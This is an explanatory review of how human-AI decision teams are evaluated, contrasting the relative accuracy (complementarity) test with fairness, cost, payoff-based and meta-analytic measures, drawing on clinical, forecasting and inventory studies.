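# Judging human-AI teams by more than relative accuracy: fairness, robustness, explainability and cost

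## How human-AI teams came to be judged by relative accuracy

In research on assisted decision-making, a human-AI team is a person who consults an AI system before making a prediction or decision, together with that system. For example, an AI suggests a diagnosis from a scan, and a clinician looks at both the scan and the suggestion before giving the final answer. Similarly, bank officers consult models that estimate the risk of default, and judges consult scores that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers usually evaluate such a team by comparing its accuracy with that of the person alone and the AI alone, regardless of how accurate any of them is in absolute terms.

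### Predictions, losses and protocols

The clinician's answer is a prediction, a claim about something not yet known for certain, such as whether a shadow on a lung is malignant. Researchers score the prediction against the ground truth, the outcome later accepted as correct, which comes from a biopsy or a later scan. The score is called a loss and measures how wrong a set of predictions is, so lower is better. For yes-or-no diagnoses, the simplest loss is the share of scans the reader gets wrong, so 12 errors in 100 scans give a loss of 0.12. For quantities such as house prices, researchers often use the average distance between the predicted and true figures.

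*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) includes one more element in its formal account of these terms: the protocol, a set of fixed rules for how the person consults the AI and how the two inputs become one final answer. A clinician who must record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion follows a different protocol from one who sees the suggestion first. The same clinician, AI and scans may produce different losses under these two protocols, so any result about a team applies to the team under a particular protocol.

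A prediction is also different from the decision based on it. Two clinicians may both put the chance of cancer at 5% and still disagree about ordering a biopsy, because one is more concerned about missing a tumour and the other about a needless procedure. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinicians do differ in their tolerance for false alarms and missed cases. The literature often ignores the difference between predictions and decisions. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (Rastogi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explicitly uses the two terms interchangeably, because it considers only decisions that rest solely on predicting some outcome. That restriction is reasonable for a theory, but few clinical decisions fit it neatly. An error rate measures how accurate the diagnoses are, but evaluating the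 biopsy decisions also requires specifying how bad each kind of mistake is.

### Augmentation and complementarity

There are two senses in which a team can be an improvement. Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone, whether or not it beats the AI. Complementarity, which some authors call synergy, means that the team has a lower loss than both:

loss(team) < min( loss(person), loss(AI) )

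The right-hand side is the smaller of the two individual losses, so the team has to beat its better member. The relative accuracy test checks whether this inequality holds on a set of cases. Any team that passes also achieves augmentation.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, illustrate the possible results with a doctor who makes predictions from medical records. The doctor's and the algorithm's average losses stay the same across the three scenarios, and only the team's loss changes.

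| Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 | Worse than either member |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 | Augmentation only |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Complementarity |

The reasons for the differences appear when the records are split by kind. Suppose there are two equally common kinds. In the first scenario the algorithm is much better on one kind (a loss of 0.35 against the doctor's 1) and slightly worse on the other (0.65 against 0.5). The doctor gets the weighting backwards, putting nine-tenths of the weight on personal judgement where the algorithm is stronger and one-tenth where it is weaker. In the second scenario the doctor gives more weight to whichever is stronger on each kind, with weights of one-quarter and three-quarters, and the team still does slightly worse than the algorithm.

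The third scenario keeps those sensible weights but changes the members so that their losses differ more. The doctor's loss is 1.15 against the algorithm's 0.2 on one kind of record, and 0.35 against 0.8 on the other. The doctor behaves as before, but the team now beats both members. Knowing whom to trust was not enough in the second scenario because the two members were too alike in where they went wrong. On each kind of record, the successful team's loss still lies between the two members' losses, so it beats them both only on average.

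### From a contest to a team

People were comparing human predictions with mechanical ones long before modern AI. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the practice to a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. For each parolee, Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable in the opinion of experts, and three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided.

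In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a book on clinical and statistical prediction, and the statistical method equalled or beat clinical judgement in every one. The book moved the question to the centre of applied psychology, according to a retrospective, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), and set off decades of further studies. Grove and Meehl later counted 136. They scored a study for one side only if the gap in accuracy was large enough to matter in practice, roughly the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that rule, 64 studies favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the clinician, even though in most of the studies the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more. Because formulas are generally cheaper to use, Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count a tie in accuracy as a win for the formula.

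This comparison treated the formula and the clinician as rivals. Many practitioners replied that they used both methods and that the two complemented each other. Grove and Meehl rejected this reply. They argued that anyone predicting how a particular prisoner or patient will fare must combine the facts into a single prediction by some method, and that a parole board cannot act on both the formula and the clinician when they disagree.

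In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured whether a human-AI team was more accurate than both the person and the AI working alone. They examined earlier studies in which people predicted more accurately after an AI had explained its recommendations. In nearly all of these studies, the AI alone scored higher than the team, though most readers had taken the results as successes. In one study, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. A study of the risk of low blood oxygen showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.66 for the person, 0.78 for the team and 0.81 for the AI, on a measure where higher is better.

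In their own experiments, they gave the human-AI team a better chance by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. They ran three tasks with 1,626 users, who judged the sentiment of beer reviews, judged the sentiment of book reviews, or answered law-school admission questions. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 0.82 for unaided people, 0.84 for the AI, and 0.89 for people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The other two tasks also produced complementarity.

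Bansal and colleagues deliberately made the conditions favourable. They removed ambiguous reviews and paid a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. The result shows that ordinary people can add something to an AI of comparable skill. It provides little evidence about teams whose AI is far stronger than the person, because the person could catch fewer of that AI's errors. Later meta-analyses are less encouraging.

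### Where the joint gain comes from

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) points to two differences that could help a clinician and an AI do better together than alone. The first is information asymmetry, where one knows things the other does not. The AI works from the pixels of a scan, while the clinician may also have talked with the patient and read the medical history. The second is capability asymmetry, where both have the same information but process it differently. An AI can pick up small variations across a very large amount of data, while a person can reason about causes and learn from a few examples.

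Either asymmetry creates room for improvement, but the team may or may not use it. Meehl's clinicians, for example, had additional information but rarely outperformed the formula. Hemmer and colleagues therefore measure the potential gain and the realised gain separately. Their worked example has 25 cases, which we can picture as scans. The AI alone misreads 13 and the clinician alone misreads 15. The AI is the better member, so the potential gain is the 13 errors that a perfect team would remove. The clinician reads 8 of those 13 scans correctly, so the team would only need to choose the clinician's answer. Both are wrong on the other 5.

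The team could still get some of those last 5 right. A clinician might suspect a malignant tumour and the AI might find no cancer, when the patient actually has a benign growth. If the clinician sees which region of the image drove the AI's answer and combines that with the patient's history, the pair may reach the benign diagnosis, which neither had proposed.

In the example, the team ends with 9 errors, a realised gain of 4 out of a possible 13, or 31%. It adopts the clinician's correct answer on 3 of the 8 scans that only the AI had misread, and correctly reads 3 of the 5 that both had misread. It also misreads 2 scans that the AI had read correctly. Comparing only the totals, 13 errors for the AI and 9 for the team, would hide both the missed opportunities and the new mistakes.

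Hemmer and colleagues then tested each asymmetry in a separate experiment. Participants answered first, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from a model that knew each house's location, size and number of rooms. About half of them also saw a photograph, which the model did not. The model alone was off by $163,080 on average. Teams without the photograph were off by $160,095, which was not significantly different, and teams with it were off by $148,009, a clear improvement. The photograph increased how much people could improve accuracy by choosing well between their own estimate and the model's, and it raised the share of that potential they achieved from 34% to 45%.

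The second experiment, with 144 people, varied capability. Participants classified distorted images with one of two AI models, both wrong on about 27% of the 15 images in the test. The researchers had trained one of them, the complementary model, to do well on images that people find hard. Teams with the ordinary model were wrong 24.7% of the time, and teams with the complementary model 14.6%. Evidently, two equally accurate models can make very unequal partners. However, the size of the effect depends partly on which images were selected. On the full set from which the 15 came, the complementary model had a higher error rate than the ordinary one (33.75% against 26.66%), and the researchers did not test which was the better partner there.

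### The case for the standard

When a hospital's clinicians make the final diagnosis, an AI's accuracy affects patients only through what the clinicians do with its output. A more accurate model may not improve the team's diagnoses if clinicians overrule it when it is right. The first attraction of the relative accuracy test is that it scores the team's final answer, which is the one patients receive. Bansal and colleagues add that substitute measures can mislead. For example, researchers have sometimes tested whether users can predict what an AI will say, but the results do not always carry over to the users' actual decisions.

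The test also identifies teams that would do better without one of their members. The hotel-review team was much more accurate than the unaided person but 12 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats an improvement on the unaided person as the minimum to expect, since a person can often achieve it just by accepting everything that a more accurate AI proposes. It is then unclear why the team needs a person, except for legal or ethical reasons.

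Much of the earlier research asked whether people trusted an AI and whether their trust matched its merits. Philosophers and experimenters disagree about what trust in a machine is, and Ferrario and colleagues, who reject complementarity as a stand-alone standard, still credit it with drawing attention away from this contested notion. Comparing losses doesn't require settling this disagreement, and it is easy to understand. It can also correct what users report about their own experience. In the beer-review experiment, 70% of the participants who received the most carefully prepared explanations called the AI's help useful, against 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the explanations brought no significant gain in accuracy.

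Developers are probably most persuaded by the argument about adoption. A team costs more to run than an AI alone and takes more organising than a person alone, so a rational developer, as Bansal and colleagues put it, would deploy one only if it added something. Complementarity is the clearest evidence that it does. Donahue and colleagues call it the "strongest incentive for adoption", though they note that a team can succeed without it. Where clinicians currently work unaided, a team that improves on them is still progress, even if it does not outperform the AI alone.

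Complementarity need not be limited to accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues remark in a footnote that it may hold on any measure of performance, and Bansal and colleagues, who measured only accuracy, encouraged others to extend the definition. Gonzalez and colleagues recently proposed a broader framework that keeps complementarity as the purpose of a team, because without it one could rely on people alone or on AI alone. They add several considerations that an error rate does not measure. People should set the goals and approve consequential decisions, because an AI system cannot bear responsibility, while the system should keep a record that others can audit. The system can search thousands of past decisions for disparities between groups, but people have to define what counts as fair and decide the cases it flags. Gonzalez and colleagues also want evaluators to look at how evenly the team's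 members share the work and how often the team recovers from its errors.

The framework synthesizes existing research and contains no new data, and the paper acknowledges that much of its evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes. The framework also doesn't include a scoring rule. Suppose a hospital's team misreads fewer scans than either the clinicians or the AI, but misreads more of them for one group of patients. The hospital would learn from the framework that accuracy and equity both matter, but not whether to keep the team.

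## What the relative accuracy test computes and what it discards

The relative accuracy test starts from three answers to each case: the person's own, the AI's and the final one. Each answer is either right or wrong, so there are eight possible combinations. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls these reliance patterns and writes each as three digits, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 101, for example, the person was right, the AI was wrong and the final answer was right.

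### From eight patterns to one answer

One of their data sets comes from orthopaedists at a Milan hospital who looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. The orthopaedists gave a diagnosis unaided, then saw the output of an AI system, and then gave a final diagnosis. The paper describes 7 orthopaedists and 12 images, which would make 84 decisions, but its table of results counts 288:

| Pattern | Person first | AI | Final | Name | Decisions |
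|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | Detrimental reliance | 4 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | Beneficial under-reliance | 10 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 9 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | Beneficial over-reliance | 38 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 5 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | Beneficial self-reliance | 45 |
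| 110 | right | right | wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 16 |
| 111 | right | right | right | Beneficial reliance | 161 |

To run the test, we add up the rows in which each party was right. The orthopaedists alone were right in 227 decisions (5 + 45 + 16 + 161), the AI in 224 and the team in 254. Dividing each party's errors by the 288 decisions gives losses of 0.212, 0.222 and 0.118. The team has the lowest loss, so it passes the test comfortably.

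The test reduces the eight counts to three totals, and the three totals to a yes, which discards much of the information in the counts. The team made 34 errors, and in 21 of them the orthopaedist had started with the right diagnosis. In 5 of those 21, the orthopaedist gave up the correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. In the other 16, the AI's diagnosis was also correct, but the orthopaedist changed theirs anyway. If the orthopaedists had kept their diagnosis whenever the AI agreed with it, they would have avoided those 16 errors but lost the 10 cases in which they corrected a shared mistake, so the team would have been right 260 times instead of 254.

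A hypothetical second team has the same three totals. In 197 cases everyone is right, in 30 the person rightly overrules the AI, in 27 the AI rightly changes the person's mind, and in 34 all three answers are wrong. This team never rejects a right answer, so it can only improve by learning something that neither member knew. The Milan team could have removed 30 of its 34 errors by choosing better among the answers it already had. The test gives both teams the same result, even though they should do quite different things to improve.

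### Human correction and algorithmic correction

Campagner and colleagues use the patterns to work out when a team will pass. Their simplest case assumes agreement, meaning that when the person and the AI give the same answer, that is also the final answer. The team can then gain or lose only where the two disagree, and it passes exactly when two conditions hold.

Human correction means that when the final answer sides with the person against the AI, the AI is wrong more often than it is right:

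Pr(101) > Pr(010)

Algorithmic correction means that when the final answer sides with the AI against the person, the person is wrong more often than right:

Pr(011) > Pr(100)

Here Pr(101) is the share of cases that show pattern 101, and the other terms are defined the same way. If the AI is the stronger member, human correction alone is enough, because a team that beats the stronger member also beats the weaker one.

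The X-ray team broke the agreement assumption 26 times, in patterns 001 and 110. For such teams Campagner and colleagues give a more general version. It amounts to saying that the team must put right more of each member's errors than it spoils of that member's correct answers. For the AI, and then for the person, this means:

Pr(001) + Pr(101) > Pr(010) + Pr(110)

Pr(001) + Pr(011) > Pr(100) + Pr(110)

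In the X-ray counts, the team corrected 55 of the AI's errors and got wrong 25 cases that the AI had right, a difference of 30. It corrected 48 of the orthopaedists' errors and got wrong 21 cases that they had right, a difference of 27. These differences equal the team's leads over the AI and over the orthopaedists, because the two inequalities are the relative accuracy test with its terms rearranged. The inequalities show where a team gained or lost its lead, but no one can use them to predict a result before collecting the counts.

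### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical data sets. In all seven, clinicians answered first, saw the AI's answer and then decided.

| Study | Clinicians | AI | Team | Overruled a wrong AI (101) | Overruled a right AI (010) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 | No |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 | No |
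| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 | No |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 | No |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 | Yes |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 | Yes |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 | Yes |

Three teams passed the test and four failed. Algorithmic correction held in every study, but human correction was missing in the four failures, where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

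The counts fit that explanation poorly. In the four failed studies, clinicians who started with the right answer kept it 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. Those who started with the wrong answer took the AI's advice only 16% to 41% of the time when it was right. Across the four studies, clinicians turned down correct advice 1,339 times and gave in to wrong advice 169 times. Human correction failed because they overruled the AI too often when it was right, which seems to have hurt these teams far more than giving in to wrong advice did. The condition is also arithmetically harder to meet with a stronger AI, because the AI is right in more of the disagreements.

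The comparison between studies is also loose because, as the paper acknowledges, it is not a controlled experiment. All four failures came from studies with a simulated AI, and both studies with a real AI passed.

A pass also doesn't mean that people used the AI well. In the ulcerative colitis study, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their wrong answer two times in three. The team still got 70 more decisions right than the clinicians alone, out of 4,336. More than half of that lead came from cases where the clinician and the AI had given the same answer, in which clinicians corrected 52 shared mistakes and changed 15 shared correct answers to wrong ones. Some of this gain may come from looking twice, which a clinician can do without AI, but the test includes all of it in the team's gain.

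### The theory behind complementarity

Ferrario and colleagues raise four objections to complementarity as a stand-alone standard. They argue that its theoretical basis is weak, that it can be established only after the fact, that it covers only relative accuracy, and that it does not account for the size of the gain or its cost.

They find existing theoretical accounts too general. Hemmer and colleagues' two asymmetries explain why a person and an AI make different errors, but not how the person and the AI compare and reconcile their answers. Rastogi and colleagues similarly complained that researchers rarely specify the mechanism by which they expect a team to do better.

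This objection is somewhat weaker now, because several formal results establish when a team can succeed. Campagner and colleagues cite a 2025 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg showing that a team generally can't achieve complementarity with a rule based only on each member's overall accuracy, so it needs some way of telling cases apart.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives a range of AI capability within which complementarity is possible. Below the range, people lose more by misusing the AI's advice than they gain from it. Above it, the AI is so good that it does better alone than with people who misuse its advice. The range narrows as the person and the AI overlap more. If the overlap is low, the lower limit disappears, and even a weak AI can help. Unlike the rearranged inequalities, this is a prediction. The four clinical failures, where the AI was already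 ahead, are at least compatible with it.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) adds that success depends on how the two members' errors correlate, since a person can't correct an AI's mistakes when both make them. Current models did not naturally meet the paper's conditions for success on a range of real forecasting tasks, and prompts designed to make a model err in different places from people had limited effect. The clinical counts partly support this. In the X-ray study, the orthopaedists and the AI were both wrong in 14 cases, the number expected if their errors were unrelated. In the electrocardiogram study, the two members shared 169 errors, when chance would have produced about 103. But the colorectal team passed even though its members shared about twice as many errors as chance would produce, so correlated errors make success harder without ruling it out.

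Existing formal work concentrates on one person and one AI, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out, but a hospital may have several clinicians and several systems. These models also do not answer the question that matters most to Ferrario and colleagues, which is what a patient can justifiably believe about the team's next answer on the basis of a past success.

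### A result that comes afterwards

A hospital can compute the three losses only once it has the ground truth. A clinician looking at a new scan can't use the test to decide whether to follow the AI, because the AI's prediction is needed only when the true diagnosis is unknown.

This objection is weak by itself. Every accuracy figure describes the past, and people still sensibly check someone's track record before relying on them. Ferrario and colleagues recognise this, and their proposal treats past complementarity as one piece of evidence among several that a team is reliable.

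The objection is stronger for teams than for an AI alone, because the relative accuracy test needs more data. A hospital needs stored predictions and later outcomes to measure an AI's accuracy. To run the relative accuracy test, it also needs to know how its clinicians would have done without the AI. A protocol that asks clinicians for an answer before showing the AI's suggestion provides this for each case, but if the suggestion appears first, the clinicians never give an unaided answer.

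In some tasks, even recording people's unaided first answers would not show how they perform without the AI. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, studied people who reorder stock period after period. Each order changes how much stock is left for the next decision, so having people answer alone and then revise after seeing the AI's advice at every step would not produce two separate records of performance. The researchers had to compare people who had the AI's help with different people who did not.

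### Relative and absolute accuracy

The third objection begins with the word "relative". Because the test compares a team only with its own members, a poor team can pass and an excellent one can fail:

| Person alone | AI alone | Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% right | 45% right | 50% right | Passes |
| 96% right | 98% right | 97.5% right | Fails |
| Any accuracy | 100% right | At most 100% right | Fails |

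Over 1,000 cases, the team that passes makes 500 errors and the team in the second row makes 25. If the task is a yes-or-no diagnosis and half the patients are ill, flipping a coin would be as accurate as the team that passes. Nobody would use the test to choose between these two teams for the same task.

The perfect AI in the last row has a loss of zero, so no team can do better. A clinician who always defers to it makes no mistakes but does not achieve complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues use this case to show that a team can be reliable without passing the test. They mention in a footnote that a tie could count as a pass. The team with the perfect AI would then pass, but so would every team whose person merely copies a better AI, and one attraction of the test was that it detected such teams. The difficulty begins well before the AI is perfect. When an AI is right 98% of the time,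 even a flawless team can beat it by only two percentage points.

The other half of the objection is that accuracy is only one of the things that matter. A team can pass the test even if its errors fall more heavily on one group of patients, constant checking tires its clinicians, or it is unclear who answers for a mistake. This is true, but the problem is hardly unique to this test, since error rates don't measure fatigue or accountability. The objection counts against people who treat a pass as sufficient reason to use a team, or a failure as sufficient reason to reject one.

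### The size and cost of the gain

The yes-or-no result hides large differences among the clinical studies. By the strict definition, a lead of one correct answer is enough to pass. The X-ray team passed by 9.4 percentage points and the ulcerative colitis team by 1.6. The team judging bleeding risk fell short of its AI by 5.6 points, while the team looking for small-bowel lesions fell short by only 21 decisions out of 4,480, or about half a percentage point. With slightly different cases, the small-bowel team might well have passed.

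The relative accuracy test also leaves out the costs of achieving a gain. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory where an examiner and a speaker-recognition tool compare recordings of robbery calls with interviews of suspects. The two usually agree, and together they are only slightly more accurate than the better of them alone. Each extra round of checking takes up the time of a scarce expert, who must document it well enough to withstand cross-examination. This delays investigations and postpones hearings. Ferrario and colleagues propose subtracting such costs from the gain in accuracy.

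### Payoffs and margins

A defender of the test can reply that the loss could be any payoff function instead of an error rate, where a payoff function is a rule that gives every combination of decision and outcome a single value. They could also reply that the test can report how far the team is ahead or behind instead of just yes or no. Ferrario and colleagues accept that both changes are possible but say that neither affects their core argument.

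But the changes can reverse a verdict. Suppose the team that was right 97.5% of the time read 1,000 scans for tumours. It made 25 errors, against 20 for the AI and 40 for the clinician. Missed tumours made up 4 of the team's errors, 12 of the AI's and 10 of the clinician's, and the rest were false alarms. If the hospital counts a false alarm as a loss of 1 and a missed tumour as a loss of 10, the team's total loss is 61, against 128 for the AI and 130 for the clinician, so the team passes even though it failed on accuracy.

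*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a scale that works with any payoff. The bottom of the scale is the payoff of the better member alone. The top is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and uses that information perfectly to choose between them. If the bottom is 80 points, the top is 90 and the real team scores 84, the team has achieved 40% of the possible gain.

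Guo and colleagues also divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an ideal decision-maker who followed the AI as often as the real team did would score 88. Then 2 of the 6 points the team missed are reliance loss and the other 4 are discrimination loss. A hospital with a large reliance loss might tell its clinicians how accurate the AI is. If discrimination loss is larger, the clinicians need help telling the AI's good advice from its bad.

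Baek and colleagues measured complementarity in profit, using a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played an inventory game with real demand data. People scored an average of 0.534 on a normalised profit scale when they had recommendations from a language model that had used a standard ordering formula. The better of the two alternatives scored 0.484, so the team's margin was about 10%. The "person alone" in this comparison also had the formula's recommendation, but no language model. This baseline is sensible for a business that already uses such formulas, but it doesn't measure how an unaided person would perform.

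Baek and colleagues also show that an average margin can mislead. Suppose that one manager scores 40 alone, another scores 60, and the AI scores 50. The weaker manager copies the AI and gets 50, and the stronger one ignores it and gets 60. The teams average 55, while the managers alone and the AI alone each average 50, so the teams pass the test. But neither team outscored both its own manager and the AI working alone.

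To check whether this explained their result, they compared two distributions of scores. If 70% of people would score below some level using the better of their own judgement and the AI's, but only 40% of teams score below it, then at least 30% of people must have gained from working with the AI. By this reasoning, at least 60% of participants gained on one of the three products, 30% on another and 36% on the third. The estimates are rough, with the first ranging from 36% to 81%, but they make it unlikely that copying or ignoring the AI accounts for the whole result.

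These changes answer the objection about the size of the gain. They also answer the objection about cost, provided that someone decides how much accuracy an hour of a clinician's time is worth. Ferrario and colleagues' proposal to subtract costs from the gain is a relative accuracy test with a margin and a wider payoff, so they concede more to the reply than they admit.

The reply doesn't remove the need for ground truth, because nobody can compute a payoff without knowing the outcome. It also doesn't explain when complementarity will occur. Relative comparison still ranks the team that is right half the time above the team that is right 97.5% of the time, because the first has a margin of plus 5 points and the second a margin of minus half a point. With a perfect AI, the best possible margin is zero, and the scale of Guo and colleagues has zero length.

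A payoff can include other criteria if they apply to a single decision, such as the kind of mistake or the minutes it took. Adding up payoffs one decision at a time will not capture a gap in error rates between two groups of patients, because that gap depends on the whole set of decisions. Payoffs computed on this year's cases also cannot show how the team will do on different cases next year.

### Why the most accurate AI may not make the best team

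Once the payoff includes a person's effort, it also affects which AI a team should use. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), model a user who sees the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and then either accepts it or does the task alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a mistake costs β points. Doing the task alone costs a further λ points of effort, and the person gets it right with probability *a*. A rational user accepts the recommendation when the AI's confidence is at least

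*a* − λ / (1 + β)

In the main experiments, the team loses 1 point for a mistake and half a point for the person's effort, and the person working alone is always right. The user therefore ignores the AI when its confidence is below 75%, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the team. The team would do better with an AI that is less accurate on the cases where it is unsure if it were also confident and correct on more of the others. Standard training optimizes accuracy on both kinds of case.

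Bansal and colleagues trained models directly on the team's expected payoff and compared them with models trained in the standard way. On an artificial data set built to illustrate the idea, training on payoff lowered a simple model's accuracy from 86% to 69% but raised the team's expected payoff from 0.52 to above 0.6.

The set-up also shows how much the relative accuracy test depends on the choice of payoff. The person working alone never errs, so no team can pass the test when the payoff is accuracy. On hospital records used to predict which patients would die, the standard model was right 88.1% of the time. Accepting all its answers would score 0.762 points per case, and the person working alone would score 0.5 after half a point is deducted for effort. The team scored higher than either, at 0.800. It makes more mistakes than the person but is still the better arrangement if the deduction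 for effort is right.

The evidence for the new training method is weaker than the evidence for the principle. Expected payoff depends on the probability that the AI assigned to the true answer. Bansal and colleagues also counted the points that teams would actually have earned, and retraining often reduced them. Across 12 combinations of data set and model type, expected payoff rose in 10, but actual payoff rose in only 3, all with artificial data. On the hospital records, actual payoff fell from 0.800 to 0.765. Retraining did not reliably find better teammates than the most accurate AI, but they do exist. An exhaustive search through very simple models found some with higher actual payoffs than the standard ones on four of six data sets, though two of the gains were under 0.01.

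All the users were simulated. They were perfectly rational and took the AI's stated confidence at face value. Bansal and colleagues warn that trusting an AI's confidence like this could be dangerous in practice, because a confident AI can fail in unexpected ways when conditions change.

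## How often teams pass the test, and what failing it shows

Three of the seven clinical teams passed the relative accuracy test, but seven studies are too few to show how common that is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, reported in 74 papers, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the team. These mostly used non-generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the numbers.

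### Two meta-analyses

Some of these experiments measured accuracy, others measured speed or the quality of a text. To put the results on one scale, both meta-analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = correction × (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

If teams average 76 marks, unaided people average 70, and the standard deviation is 12, g is about 0.5. The correction for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences, lowers the result by about 2% when each group has 20 people. For measures where less is better, such as errors or minutes, the researchers reverse the sign so that a positive g always means the team did better. Each comparison gives one effect size, so an experiment with several conditions or measures contributes several.

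| | 2024 analysis | *AutoAnalysis* |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effect sizes, team against person alone | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average g | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Effect sizes, team against better member | 370 | 171 |
| Average g | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

In both periods, the average team did better than the person alone but worse than its better member. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second is close to an independent replication, although the same researchers designed both.

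The figure of −0.35 comes from only 54 experiments. The others in *AutoAnalysis* didn't test the AI alone, so nobody knows whether their teams would have passed. The 54 may also be unusual, and excluding 8 statistical outliers reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

Neither average shows how many teams pass the test. More than 90% of the variation between effect sizes in each analysis reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, so many individual teams could pass even though the average is −0.35. The test is also demanding because the researchers identify the better member after seeing the results. A hospital choosing between its clinicians and an AI beforehand might choose wrongly.

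Pooling also counts a gain of half a standard deviation in speed the same as an equal gain in accuracy or creative quality, though a hospital would value them very differently. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this. They also found that smaller experiments reported larger gains over unaided people, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished, so the 0.53 may be too high. They found no significant sign of this pattern in the comparison with the better member.

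The automated pipeline could also have missed studies or misread them. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from a different developer checked another 30 per stage. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These results are encouraging, but the samples were small.

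### Which teams do better

In the 2024 analysis, the strongest predictor of success was which member was better alone. When the person was better, teams beat both members by an average of 0.46. When the AI was better, they fell short of it by 0.54. One of the experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
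|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. But in more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, so the pattern may instead mean that teams do better when the stronger member makes that decision. The data can't separate the two explanations, because the AI made the final decision in too few systems.

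In *AutoAnalysis*, teams gained more over unaided people when the AI was the better member. A team with a strong AI is therefore more likely to achieve augmentation but, according to the 2024 figures, less likely to achieve complementarity.

The type of task also mattered in the 2024 results. Teams choosing between fixed options did worse than their better member by 0.27, while teams creating something, such as text or an image, did better by 0.19. The second figure comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. This is possibly because creative work is easier to divide. A person can decide what a picture should show and leave the routine detail to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments both members answered the whole question.

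This suggests giving each member a different part of the task. The 2024 analysis had only four effect sizes from teams that worked this way, too few to support a conclusion. *AutoAnalysis* found that dividing the work was associated with better team results relative to both the person alone (p = 0.005) and the better member (p = 0.031). The second result is weak evidence because the researchers tested many characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. They describe these analyses as exploratory.

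Some of the failures may come from how researchers run experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 studies told participants the right answers, so most participants had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Teams with this feedback were 0.12 ahead of their better member on average, and teams without it were 0.17 behind. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. If feedback helps, a fact-checker who soon learns the truth would benefit more than a clinician who waits months for an outcome.

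### What no fixed rule can guarantee

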